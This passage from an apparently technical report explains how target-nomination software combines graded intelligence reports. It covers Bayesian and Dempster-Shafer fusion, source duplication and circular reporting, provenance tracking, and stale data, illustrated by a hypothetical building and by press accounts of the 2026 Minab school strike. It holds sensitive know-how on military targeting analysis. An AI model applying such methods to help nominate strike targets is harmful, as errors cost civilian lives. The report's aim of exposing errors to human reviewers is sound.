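Both methods can hide a contradiction. Suppose one source supports "command post" at 0.9 and another supports "not a command post" at 0.9. Dempster's rule discards the conflict of 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) and scales up what is left. Each claim ends with 0.47, and the unknown share is 0.05, lower than the 0.10 that each source started with. In the Bayesian calculation, ratios of 10 and 1/10 multiply to 1, so the probability is the same as it was before either report. The record should keep the size of the conflict, because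 a reviewer will want to know why two good sources disagree.

### Unknown, worthless and misleading sources

The letters E and F are hard to use in both methods. E covers both sources whose reports are unrelated to the truth and sources that actively mislead, and these need different calculations.

| Source | Bayesian updating | Dempster-Shafer discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (F) | An average over the kinds of source it might be | No single reliability value, so a range of results |
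| Worthless (E) | A ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged | A reliability of 0, which makes all the support unknown |
| Misleading (E) | A ratio below 1, which lowers the odds | No place for it without an extra rule |

R2 is graded F2, yet the program gave it a ratio of 3. To justify that number, an analyst would have to consider what kinds of sources the partner service might be using. Suppose some are well placed and would report a command post at 80% of real command posts and 20% of other buildings, while the rest are guessing and would report one at 50% of both. If the two kinds of source are equally common, the averages are 65% and 35%, and the ratio is about 1.9. For the ratio to be 3, five in six of the partner's sources would have to be well placed. Nobody in the example has checked whether they are, so the record should label the 3 as an assumption.

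Because R2's source is unknown, a programmer using Dempster-Shafer discounting would do better to calculate the result for every reliability from 0 to 1 than to give R2 a reliability of 0, which would treat the source as worthless. If R2's undiscounted support is 0.8 and R1's discounted support is 0.6, their combined support lies between 0.6 and 0.92, assuming the reports are independent. The width of that range shows a reviewer how much identifying R2's source could change the result.

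A report from a deceptive source can be evidence against what it claims. Suppose a double agent wants to draw attacks onto civilian buildings, and reports a command post at 10% of actual command posts and 40% of other buildings. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so the agent's report should lower the probability that a building is a command post. Ordinary discounting can't lower it because it moves support only to "unknown". A programmer would have to add a rule that moves some of that support to "not a command post".

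Some of the logical systems that Icard surveys distinguish falsifiers, who report false information, from misinformers, who report only false information. On a yes-or-no question, a known misinformer would be as useful as a perfect source. But intelligence services are seldom certain that a source is a misinformer, and a competent double agent will include enough true reports to keep a good reliability grade.

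A report from a D source can have a likelihood ratio above 1, even though the grade's definition says the source is unreliable more often than not. Suppose an informant has to name the one headquarters among 100 buildings and is right one time in five. The report raises the probability for the named building from 1% to 20%, a likelihood ratio of about 25. The ratio depends on what the source was asked as well as on how often it is right.

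### The NATO identification standard

NATO has standardised a Bayesian method for identifying aircraft, ships and other objects. A catalogue entry for the standard, *STANAG 4162* (2009), "Identification Data Combining Process", lists its chapters and marks that edition as superseded. Bodenmüller's paper *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* publishes the formulas, describes the process and extends it to sources the standard did not cover.

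Each source makes a declaration, such as "military vehicles detected". The software looks up how probable that declaration is for each state the source can detect. For R4, the probability is 80% if vehicles are present and 10% if they are absent. The pair (0.8, 0.1) is called a likelihood vector.

Operators want to know about buildings rather than vehicles, so the software uses a second table, the mapping matrix, to translate the vector. In the Building 14 example, military vehicles stand outside five in seven command posts and one in seven other buildings:

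command post: 0.8 × 5/7 + 0.1 × 2/7 = 0.6

other building: 0.8 × 1/7 + 0.1 × 6/7 = 0.2

This gives the same ratio of 3 as the classifier test. The software then multiplies the translated vectors from all sources and applies Bayes' rule. The prior, called the force mix ratio, is the relative expectation of finding each class of object in the area.

The process usually doesn't end with a probability. The software uses a loss table, which states how bad each possible mistake would be, and proposes the identity with the lowest expected loss. Suppose that calling a civilian building a command post has a loss of 100, missing a real command post has a loss of 1, and correct answers have no loss. For Building 14 the expected losses are:

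propose "command post": 1/41 × 100 = 2.44

propose "other building": 40/41 × 1 = 0.98

The software would propose "other building" despite a probability of 0.976 that the building is a command post. It would propose "command post" only if mistaking another building for a command post counted as less than 40 times as bad as mistaking a command post for another building. According to Bodenmüller, the loss values change with circumstances, for instance when the alert state moves from peace to tension. The same five items could therefore produce a nomination on one day but not on another. A reviewer can't detect this unless the record identifies the loss table used.

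The process has useful safeguards against hidden contradictions. It compares every pair of translated vectors and alerts the operator if, for example, one makes a class very likely and another makes it very unlikely. It would find no such pair for Building 14, because the calculation did not include R6. Another test compares the combined evidence with the prior, and might raise an alert here because the evidence strongly favours a command post and the prior was only 10%.

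Admiralty letters could fit into the first table. Software already uses different versions of that table depending on how confidently a report is matched to a tracked object, and a programmer could add versions for sources graded B and D. Somebody would still have to supply the probabilities. Bodenmüller's table for ship transponders, whose signals are easy to fake, has the placeholders A, B and C instead of numbers, so outsiders can't see how much weight a navy gives those signals.

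The standard also has a chapter on dependencies between sources. The chapter's title shows that NATO recognised the problem of treating related reports as independent, but the catalogue does not describe the solution.

### Keeping the letter and the number through fusion

A program can use separate grades only if it keeps the items separate until it applies the grades. Sidheekh and colleagues contrast early fusion, which merges the raw data or features from every source, with late fusion, which makes a prediction from each source and then combines the predictions. Early fusion makes it hard to recover how credible each source was. With late fusion, the program can attach a B2 grade to R1, although a neural network that combines the predictions can obscure each item's contribution.

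Sidheekh and colleagues describe several earlier ways of using reliability in late fusion. Nimier (1998) multiplied each source's contribution by a reliability coefficient based on knowledge of the subject and the context. A camera's coefficient could fall in haze while its letter grade stayed the same. Others learned the coefficients from past cases, adjusting them until the fused answers were close to the known ones. This is practical for a classifier with thousands of test images, but probably not for an informant with 12 reports.

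Rogova and Nimier (2004) used a weighted average. Applied to R1's support of 0.8 with a weight of 0.75, and R3's 0.5 with a weight of 1, an average gives:

(0.75 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5) / 1.75 = 0.63

Dempster-Shafer theory gave 0.8 for the same two items. The results differ because an average can't exceed its highest input. Ten copies of one report therefore can't raise the result, which is an advantage when sources may overlap, but neither can agreement among ten honest, independent witnesses. Sidheekh and colleagues consider weighted averages too simple for complex relations between sources.

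The correlation method that Cholvy developed with Besombes and Nimier deals with credibility instead. A record for Building 14 would keep ten correlations for its five items. This preserves far more information than a single number, but the record would need a separate entry for reliability.

Subjective logic, another approach in Icard's survey, expresses each assessment as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, plus a base rate. The method converts the letter and the number to this form and combines them by discounting. Unlike plain discounting, it can distinguish an unknown source (high uncertainty) from a misleading one (high disbelief). Icard objects that people would supply these values as inconsistently as they read the old grades. The objection is fair, but it applies to every method here, including the ratio of 4 for R1.

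### Giving the fused result a grade

After calculating a probability, a staff may want to grade the nomination using the Admiralty code, which is brief and familiar. Grades could also help sort a list of several hundred nominations. *0033 ADR confidence scoring*, a software project's design note, favours the code partly because programs can store, search and compare it.

The first problem is choosing the grade. For the three graded items on Building 14 (B2, F2 and B3), taking the worst letter and the worst number gives F3, if F counts as the worst letter, and taking the best of each gives B2. Both rules have counterparts in possibility theory, where, as Icard explains, some methods never give a result above the lowest input and others never give one below the highest. Converting the 0.976 with the STIX table gives a 1, "confirmed by other sources", which would be correct only if R1 and R2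 had different origins, and nobody has established that they do.

The letter grade is no easier to assign. It could reflect how often the fusion program's past nominations were right. But Kott and Milks (2016) point out in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* that this record also depends on the enemies and sensors involved. A program that earned a B against an enemy who never used decoys might deserve a much lower grade against one who did.

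Kott and Milks propose comparing a fusion program with an accepted standard, such as human experts who receive the same information. In tests for the US defence research agency DARPA, commanders in simulated street battles had four human assistants in half the games and a fusion program in the other half. The opposing team could use deception and did not know which kind of opponent it faced. This is a fairer test, but it can show only that the program does at least as well as a human staff, and the same decoys may fool both about the same building.

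A composite grade also becomes misleading when somebody passes it on. Suppose an ally already holds R1 and then receives "Building 14, command post, B1". The ally can't see that the B1 grade already includes R1, and may count the informant twice. According to Bodenmüller, military data links such as Link 16 have a similar weakness because they send the final identification, and the receiver can't assess its basis. Bodenmüller prefers to exchange the likelihood vectors. An early prototype by Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, gave operators a recommendation and whatever explanation they wanted.

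The case against a composite grade is stronger, at least for a decision to attack. A staff can sort its list by probability and give reviewers the separate grades in one short entry:

> The probability that the target is a command post is 0.976, calculated from prior odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratios are 4 for R1 (graded B2), 3 for R2 (F2), 2 for R3 (B3), 3 for R4 (a tested classifier) and 5 for R5 (ungraded, last checked seven years ago). The calculation assumes that all five are independent, but R1 and R2 may share a source.

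This takes perhaps 20 seconds to read. A reviewer with only five seconds can still read the last sentence, which a B1 grade would not have included.

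## Keeping each report traceable and spotting shared origins

According to the short entry for Building 14, R1 and R2 may share a source. Suppose a liaison officer asks the partner service and learns that the informant behind R1 told both services the same story. R2 then adds almost nothing. It reduces the chance that R1's officer misheard the informant, but not the chance that the informant is wrong or lying.

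The program had multiplied the odds by 3 for R2. Without that factor, the product of the ratios falls from 360 to 120, and the odds become 120 to 9:

120 / (120 + 9) = 0.930

The correction lowers the probability only slightly from the 0.976 in the first calculation, but it raises the expected share of wrong nominations from one in 41 to one in 14. At 340 nominations a day, that is about 24 errors instead of eight. The correction is larger where command posts are rarer. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the probability falls from 0.78 to 0.55.

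Some grades change as well. If an officer had raised R1 to a 1, "confirmed by other sources", because R2 agreed with it, that grade would now have no basis. R1's actual grade of 2, "probably true", still stands because the officer who graded it compared it only with R3 and R5. A stricter officer who had first given R1 a 3 and raised it to a 2 when R2 arrived would have to change it back to a 3. Software that converts probabilities to grades with the STIX table would not make these corrections, since 93 still converts to "confirmed by other sources".

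### Circular reporting

Circular reporting, or false confirmation, occurs when information seems to come from several independent sources but really comes from one. The encyclopedia article *Circular reporting* notes that it often results from carelessness, but a source can also arrange it deliberately. An informant paid by two services has an obvious motive to do this. The article's classic intelligence case is the Niger uranium forgeries of 2002, false documents about a sale of uranium to Iraq.

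Software can also feed its own output back to itself. Engineers with abstracts in the digital library of SPIE, the optics society, call this "self-intoxication", meaning that a platform reuses its own data and wrongly raises its confidence. Suppose staff enter Building 14 in the facility database as a command post because of this nomination. On its next run, the program could read that entry as a new item. If it gave the entry a ratio of 5, as it did for R5, the probability would rise from 0.930 to 0.985, even though nobody had looked at the building again.

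Reports from different sources can overlap too. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists shared prior assumptions, overlapping observations and relayed information among the reasons robots' estimates may be correlated. In the Building 14 example, the radio in R3 could be mounted in one of the vehicles in R4. The receiver and the camera would then have recorded the same truck, and the ratios of 2 and 3 would together overstate the evidence. Somebody has to compare the reports' times and positions to detect this, because a list of sources can't reveal it.

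### What lineage has to store

Lineage is the recorded chain from an output back to the items and processing steps that produced it. To expose the problem with R2, it has to include an identifier for the original source, a link from each report to whatever it came from, and every step in between.

*PROV-DM* (2013), a recommendation from the web standards organisation W3C, is a general model for such chains, so developers don't need to invent a format. Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing data, summarises the model's three core types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing. An activity takes place over time and uses or affects entities. An agent bears responsibility for an activity or for an entity's existence. The table applies these types to part of the example, with h standing for the informant.

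| Record | PROV type | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Informant h | Agent | None |
| Statement to the first service | Entity | Attributed to h |
| Statement to the partner service | Entity | Attributed to h (previously unknown) |
| R1 | Entity | Derived from the first statement |
| R2 | Entity | Derived from the statement to the partner |
| Fusion run | Activity | Used R1 to R5 |
| Nomination of Building 14 | Entity | Generated by the fusion run |

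A program that follows the links back from the nomination reaches h, the informant's identifier, twice. The informant made two separate statements, so comparing documents would not have revealed the duplication. The identifier therefore has to be assigned to the informant rather than to each statement.

PROV also distinguishes kinds of derivation, including revision, quotation and primary source. The Python library prov stores them all in one class and labels each with its kind. If a developer exported the links without the labels, a corrected version of R1, which should replace the original, would look the same as a report that merely quoted R1, which should not count as additional evidence.

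The links can also stop the database loop. If the new entry for Building 14 links to the nomination, the program can avoid counting any item that derives from its own earlier output about the same building.

### Writing the nomination as an expression

Once every item has a source identifier, a program can write the nomination as an algebraic expression. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced this method, called provenance semirings, in 2007. A semiring is a set of values with addition and multiplication that follow most of the usual rules, but without subtraction or division. *Provenance for Regular Path Queries* (2020) credits them with showing that all the major forms of provenance fit into this one framework.

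Multiplication stands for using data together, and addition for using one item or another, as *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) explains. Let u be R2's unknown source, r the receiver behind R3, v the camera behind R4, and d the survey behind R5. The fusion program used all five together:

h · u · r · v · d

When u turns out to be h, this becomes:

h² · r · v · d

If we count copies, the expression has five factors, one for each report. To count distinct sources, a program can use a function from *Query By Provenance* (2016) that drops all exponents and coefficients, which leaves four factors, h · r · v · d. If we use one likelihood ratio for each source, with R1's ratio for h, the product is 4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 120, which gives the corrected probability of 0.930.

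Addition becomes useful when the program works by rules. Suppose it nominates a building if at least one report calls it a command post and at least one other item indicates military use:

(h + u) · (r + v + d)

This expression multiplies out to six terms, so Building 14 satisfies the rule in six ways. Replacing u with h gives 2hr + 2hv + 2hd, which is still six ways if we count copies, but only three once the program drops the coefficients. Every term now contains h, so if the informant turns out to be a fabricator, the program can set h to 0 and the whole expression becomes 0. If u were still treated as a separate source, three terms would have survived.

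The same expression can show who may see the evidence. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* gives a version for security classifications, in which items used together take the strictest marking and alternatives take the least strict. Suppose R1 and R2 are Secret, R3 is Top Secret, and R4 and R5 are Confidential. The first bracket is then Secret and the second is Confidential, so together they are Secret. An ally with a Secret clearance could therefore see at least one complete argument for the nomination.

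According to *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022), the values attached to facts can also be levels of trust. Using Admiralty grades as these values would first require a rule for multiplying them, such as a B2 by a B3, and nobody has settled on one.

Simplifying an expression too far can remove supporting evidence. *PUG* (2018), which describes a system for explaining query results, reduces the expression p³ + 2pqr first to p + pqr and then to p. The last step makes sense for a database, because if p is enough by itself, an argument that also needs q and r is redundant. In a target file, the same step would reduce h + hr to h and delete r, the intercept that supports the informant. The record should keep the full expression, since a program can calculate the simpler ones from it but can't reconstruct it once it has been simplified.

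A service wouldn't need a new database for this, because *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) obtains the expressions by rewriting the queries, which doesn't depend on one database product. A more serious limit is that the basic method covers only queries without negation, so it can't express a rule such as "unless the address has a clinic".

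### A cautious rule for tracks

When nobody has recorded the lineage of two positions or tracks (estimates of where an object is and how it is moving), engineers can still fuse them safely using covariance intersection. This method doesn't require knowing how the estimates are related. J. K. Uhlmann published an early paper on the problem of fusing such estimates in 1996.

Each estimate x has a covariance P, which measures its uncertainty. The fused estimate is:

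P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the program normally chooses the value that minimizes the fused uncertainty. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds both inverse covariances in full. Here they are weighted by ω and 1 − ω, which add up to 1, so a copied estimate can't add precision.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates this with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Fusion would reduce the variance to 0.5 if the estimates were independent, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. If two offices report the position of R3's transmitter using the same bearing, a program that assumes the reports are independent might underestimate the error enough to place the transmitter inside Building 14 instead of next door.

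Covariance intersection can still reduce the overall error when the two estimates are accurate in different directions. Suppose one office has an error of about 10 metres north to south and 20 metres east to west, and the other has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives an error of about 13 metres in both directions. Assuming the estimates are independent would give about 9 metres.

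*State Estimation* (2026) states that the result is consistent for any ω between 0 and 1, meaning that its stated precision is no greater than the inputs justify. This holds only if the original covariances didn't understate the errors. But the method is pessimistic because it treats the data as completely correlated and can't use any independent information they contain. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) examines a variant that handles the possibly correlated part of each estimate separately from the independent part.

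*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends first having each robot send only what its new measurements add, instead of its full estimate, and using covariance intersection if that isn't enough. It also advises engineers to keep checking whether errors are larger than predicted, because a persistent mismatch suggests that they have overlooked a correlation. A targeting staff could make a similar check by following up nominations that were given a probability of about 0.93 and counting how many were correct.

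Covariance intersection doesn't apply directly to a claim such as "this is a command post", but a programmer can borrow the idea by raising the ratios of two reports suspected of sharing an origin to powers that add up to 1. The combined ratio for R1 and R2 is then at most 4, the larger of the two. The program would have given a probability of 0.930 before anyone called the partner. But applying the same rule to all five items would allow a ratio of at most 5 and a probability of at most 0.357, which is far too low if most of them are independent. The rule is therefore best kept for pairs that somebody has flagged.

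### Formats that carry grades with each item

JC3IEDM, a common data model for exchanging information between command systems, attaches an assessment to individual statements. NATO members ratified it as STANAG 5525 in 2007, according to Norway's defence research institute, FFI. A presentation by the German institute Fraunhofer FKIE shows reporting data and a candidate target list among the model's basic elements, so the same format can hold both a target and the reports about it.

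*An Object-Oriented XML Schema for the MIP Joint Command, Control, and Consultation* (Gerz, Loaiza and Chaum, 2006) uses a fictional minefield as an example. The entry that records it as operational and active has the credibility code RPTFCT, short for "reported as a fact". The entry also gives the time of the report (09:49), the time from which the status applied (09:45) and the Canadian brigade that reported it. These details belong to that one status, and when the status changes, the new entry gets its own code and times.

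Every status update must identify the reporting organisation, which isn't necessarily the original source. R1 would identify the agency that runs the informant and R2 would identify the partner service, so the two would look independent.

Specialists in computer security use a lighter method. MISP, a platform for sharing information about attacks, has tags for the Admiralty code, and *Admiralty Scale* gives the form for a B source:

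`admiralty-scale:source-reliability="b"`

A second tag holds the credibility number. Programs can search these tags and copy them between systems, but a tag doesn't show who assigned the grade, when they assigned it, or which reports they compared first. *Reliability and Confidence*, from the documentation for OpenCTI, another security product, describes a reliability rating and a confidence level from 0 to 100 on each entity. Each organisation can set its own labels for the confidence scale, so a 70 may mean something different on another installation.

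The same grade can mean different things in different systems. IMSMA Wiki's *Information Classification* describes a landmine-clearance database with separate fields for the source (A to F) and the information (1 to 6). A 2 in that database means "possible", which is closer to NATO's 3, "possibly true". If a program copied a mine-clearance B2 into a target file as a NATO B2, it would raise the report's credibility rating by about one level.

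Europol, the European Union's police agency, works under a legal duty to grade information. Article 29 of its founding regulation, which Statewatch's *EU* (2018) reproduces, requires member states to assess what they send "as far as possible". An A source is beyond doubt or has always proved reliable, a B source has mostly proved reliable, a C source has mostly proved unreliable, and X means that nobody can assess it. The numbers record how the source came to know the information:

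| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy not in doubt |
| 2 | The source knows it personally, but the official passing it on does not |
| 3 | The source does not know it personally, but other recorded information corroborates it |
| 4 | The source does not know it personally, and nothing can corroborate it |

Like the British police scale, Europol's separates direct knowledge from hearsay. But its definition of code 3 doesn't require the corroborating information to have a different origin. If a second-hand story reached Europol by two routes, one version could be used to corroborate the other.

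Europol can't change a member state's grade without that state's agreement. Designers of fusion software should copy this rule, because it keeps a later assessment from overwriting the original. If a report arrives without a grade and Europol can't agree on one with the sender, Europol must assign X and 4. The 4 is a poor default, because it means the source lacks personal knowledge, which nobody has established.

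Article 38 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/794 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) also requires Europol to store personal data so that their source can be established. The "source" is the state, body or company that supplied the data, so this rule wouldn't have exposed R2 either. The duties may change, since the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would repeal and replace the 2016 regulation.

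### Trained fusion models

Tracing becomes harder when a trained model does the fusion. In the Bayesian calculation, R4 multiplies the odds by 3 whatever the other items are. A neural network may have learned that vehicles matter only when there is a radio nearby, so R4 would have no fixed effect on the result. The record can list the inputs and the model version, but it can't list a fixed multiplier for R4.

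The developer can still run the model again with inputs removed and store the results. Suppose a trained model replaced the calculation for Building 14 and gave these invented scores:

| Inputs removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| R1 | 0.95 |
| R2 | 0.95 |
| R1 and R2 | 0.60 |
| R3 | 0.80 |
| R4 | 0.80 |
| R3 and R4 | 0.78 |

Like the removal test for citations, this test can miss duplicates. Removing R1 or R2 alone lowers the score by only 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.37. By contrast, removing R3 or R4 alone lowers it by 0.17, but removing both lowers it by only 0.19, because the model uses them as a pair. A reviewer who saw only the single removals would conclude that the nomination depended mainly on the radio and the vehicles, when it depended on one informant.

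With five inputs, the program can test all 32 combinations. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations but only 435 pairs, so the program could test each input, each pair, and any larger group that shares a source. The record should also state how the developer removed an input. If every case in the model's training data included an intercept, the model may produce an odd score when that field is blank, and the change in score would then be weak evidence of how much the score depended on R3.

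Removing inputs doesn't reveal what the model learned from. If a service had used h's earlier reports to label buildings as command posts in the training data, the model might have learned to recognise the buildings that h calls command posts. Its agreement with R1 would then be another form of circular reporting, even if R4 were the only input. The lineage of a trained model therefore has to include the labels in its training data and the people who supplied them.

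### When a service can't share the identifier

An identifier that reveals duplicate reports can also reveal the informant behind them. A partner service has good reason to withhold it, since a leak could get the informant killed. Police forces have the same concern. Under the handling codes that Statewatch lists, H2 forbids passing information on without the provider's permission.

Replacing the informant's name with a code doesn't remove the risk. If every report from the informant carried the code h, a reader could collect them and work out who had been present at all the events they describe. Scrambling the name with a standard formula is not much better, because anyone with a list of likely names could scramble those and look for a match. It would also fail to link the reports if the informant had given the two services different names.

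It would be safer for a small office that both services trust with their source files to issue codes that apply only within one nomination. R1 and R2 would both show h in the Building 14 file, while the same informant's reports on convoys would have other codes elsewhere. Only the office could connect them, for example to find every affected nomination if the informant proved to be a fabricator. Still, each service could tell from the matching codes that its informant also talks to the other.

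If the partner refuses, the record should state that. JC3IEDM's successor, the MIP Information Model, can record why a value is missing, according to *MIP Information Model (MIM)* (2026), an unofficial training draft from USAREUR-AF, the US Army's headquarters in Europe. The reasons include "unknown" and "not divulged". An unknown source calls for more investigation, while an undivulged one calls for a request to compare files. Until somebody answers that request, the program can show 0.976 for separate sources and 0.930 for a shared one, and the reviewer should use the lower figure.

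## Recording the age of evidence and reports that contradict it

The 0.930 probability for Building 14 still includes R5, a database entry that nobody has checked for seven years, and leaves out R6, the clinic listing. Press reports describe the same two faults in a real case, the US strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school during morning lessons. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard navy base, in a building that had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that a fence had separated the two sites at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building had been removed, and the building had gained three public entrances,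 a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. An image from December 2025 showed people playing in the yard, according to 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Xinhua article based on CNN's reporting.

Reports differ on how many people the strike killed. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis in Just Security, gives at least 165 dead, including teachers and parents. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the lowest recent total, 156 civilians, including 120 children.

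The Pentagon has not published its review. Cohen reports that, according to lawmakers, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April to Central Command, which ran the campaign. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that top officials meant to withhold the review until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and on 26 November O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased. Most of what outsiders know about the error therefore comes from anonymous officials, and the review may contradict some of it.

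### How the entry stayed "military"

The Defense Intelligence Agency gave Central Command "target coding" that still labelled the school building as military, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times. Central Command officers used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old agency data against newer imagery. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

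One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst logged remarks in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and they never reached the people who planned the strike, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Its headline describes a note "saying one was a school", but the article mentions only changes. The wording matters because a program could easily detect that "school" conflicts with "military", but it might miss the conflict in "new wall and entrance".

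CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", Cohen reports. The alerts were built into the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both target databases, the older MIDB and its intended replacement MARS, showed that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it, 袁 writes. Short of time, analysts started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to US forces. When the war began, information on some lower-priority targets was still ten years old.

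It made sense to check the launchers first, but a fixed base would still have been there a day later, so commanders could have postponed that strike until somebody had checked the entry. The commanders might reply that the base's boats and crews would have left by then. In any case, a general warning about Iranian targets doesn't show which entries are riskiest, so staff need a date on each entry to sort them.

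The site was among the candidates entered into Maven, which output it as a recommended target for the first day. Torpey reports that officials told Bloomberg some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, although it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. Palantir has since added features that check for reasons to disqualify a target, and these features have reportedly caught some anomalies.

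Palantir may be right about its contract, but users still need to know which checks the software has run. A line beside the recommendation stating that the software had not checked for contradictions would have corrected their assumption.

In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably human and unlikely to have come from new technology. The former officials and other sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) also blamed the people who had built the target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this error, because an internet search or a closer look at the imagery could have revealed the school. By September, officials involved in the review described overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. These accounts are compatible, since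 staff let the entry go out of date and some users then relied on software to detect the problem. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies current tasks.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Outdated information led to a similar error long before militaries used AI for targeting. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because it used old maps. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that year that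 database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". He also testified that none of the databases used to validate targets contained the embassy's correct location.

The two cases call for different entries in an evidence record. In Minab, the analyst's remarks were in a system that the planners did not search. In Belgrade, a search could not have revealed the mistake, because all the databases were wrong about the embassy. An entry of "No conflict found" would have been accurate but falsely reassuring. The record therefore has to name each database searched and give the date of its last update on the area.

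This applies to the no-strike list too. A former Pentagon employee told TribLive that Pentagon staff knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after cuts to the office. Central Command's spokesman denied reports that only one person at the command was assigned to the mission, but gave no further details.

### Why an Admiralty grade has no date

Neither character of an Admiralty grade depends on when the source made the observation. If a surveyor had correctly recorded the Minab building as part of the base in 2012, and an officer had graded the report A1, that grade would still be fair today. But the report would be evidence only that the building was military in 2012, and a nomination needs evidence that it is military now.

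It is better to store a report's dates in separate fields than to downgrade the report as it gets older. If a service downgraded the number by, say, one level every two years, a 4 would mean either that the report conflicts with other information or that it is old, and a reader couldn't tell which. Evidence also ages at different rates. The vehicles in R4 may leave within an hour, while a large building often keeps the same function for years. ICD 206 lets analysts mention age in the source descriptor, but a program can't reliably sort items by free text.

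Each item needs two dates. The date observed is when a person or sensor last saw what the item describes. The date last checked is when somebody last compared the item with newer evidence. If opening a record were enough to reset the second date, the Minab entry could have looked recent after every review, even though the imagery used was seven years old, according to *The New York Times* as cited by The Decoder. A check should count only if the record identifies the newer evidence and its date.

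The age of R5 also affects its likelihood ratio. Suppose that just after a survey, the database lists 50% of command posts and 10% of other buildings as "military", which gives the original ratio of 5. One building in ten is a command post, so 14% of all buildings have the entry. If a building has since changed to an unrelated use, the old entry is no evidence of its present function, and the chance of finding "military" there is 14% whatever the building is now.

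| Buildings that have changed use | "Military" at today's command posts | "Military" at today's other buildings | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Half | 32% | 12% | 2.7 |
| All | 14% | 14% | 1 |

Nobody has counted how many buildings near Building 14 have changed use in seven years. The staff therefore decide that R5 is too old to count and give it a ratio of 1 until somebody checks it. The odds fall from 120 to 9 to 24 to 9:

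24 / (24 + 9) = 0.727

More than one in four nominations with this probability would be wrong. The ratio of 1 is cautious, and the middle row of the table would give a probability of 0.877. But if old entries kept most of their weight, staff would have less reason to check them.

Removing R5 also undermines the grades of other items. The officer gave the intercept R3 a 3 by comparing it with R5 alone, and would have given it a 6 without R5. R1's ratio can stay at 4, because it measures what the informant's report adds. But the probability after R3 and R1 falls to 0.47, which the STIX table converts to a 3, "possibly true", instead of R1's 2. When an item expires, the software should list all the grades that relied on it so that officers can reconsider them.

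An old, unchecked entry that protects a building, such as "hospital", should continue to block an attack until somebody shows that it is no longer true. This follows from the law of war. If there is doubt about whether an object normally used for civilian purposes is serving the military, attackers must presume that it is not, as Just Security explains. Staff do not need proof that an old "military" entry is wrong to stop using it as a reason to attack.

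### Looking for evidence against the nomination

Even if R1 to R5 were all true and perfectly cited and graded, the file would still mislead a reviewer because it would contain nothing about the clinic. Software that collects only evidence that fits a nomination will produce files like this, even when every statement in them is true. Torpey notes that the Minab school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but the entry used for targeting still listed it as "military".

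If a file contains no contrary evidence, either somebody looked and found none or nobody looked. Suppose a search of public listings finds a clinic, school or similar civilian use at 8% of command posts and 40% of other buildings. Finding such a listing has a likelihood ratio of 0.08/0.40, or 0.2, for a command post. Searching and finding nothing has a ratio of 0.92/0.60, or 1.53, which slightly strengthens the case for a command post. If nobody searches, the ratio is 1 and the case is no stronger or weaker than before.

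For Building 14 a search finds R6. The odds fall from 24 to 9 to 4.8 to 9:

4.8 / (4.8 + 9) = 0.348

The building is now more likely not to be a command post. If the search had found nothing, the probability that it is one would have risen to 0.803. Without a search, the probability should stay at 0.727. A program that treated the lack of a listing as a search that found nothing would overstate it.

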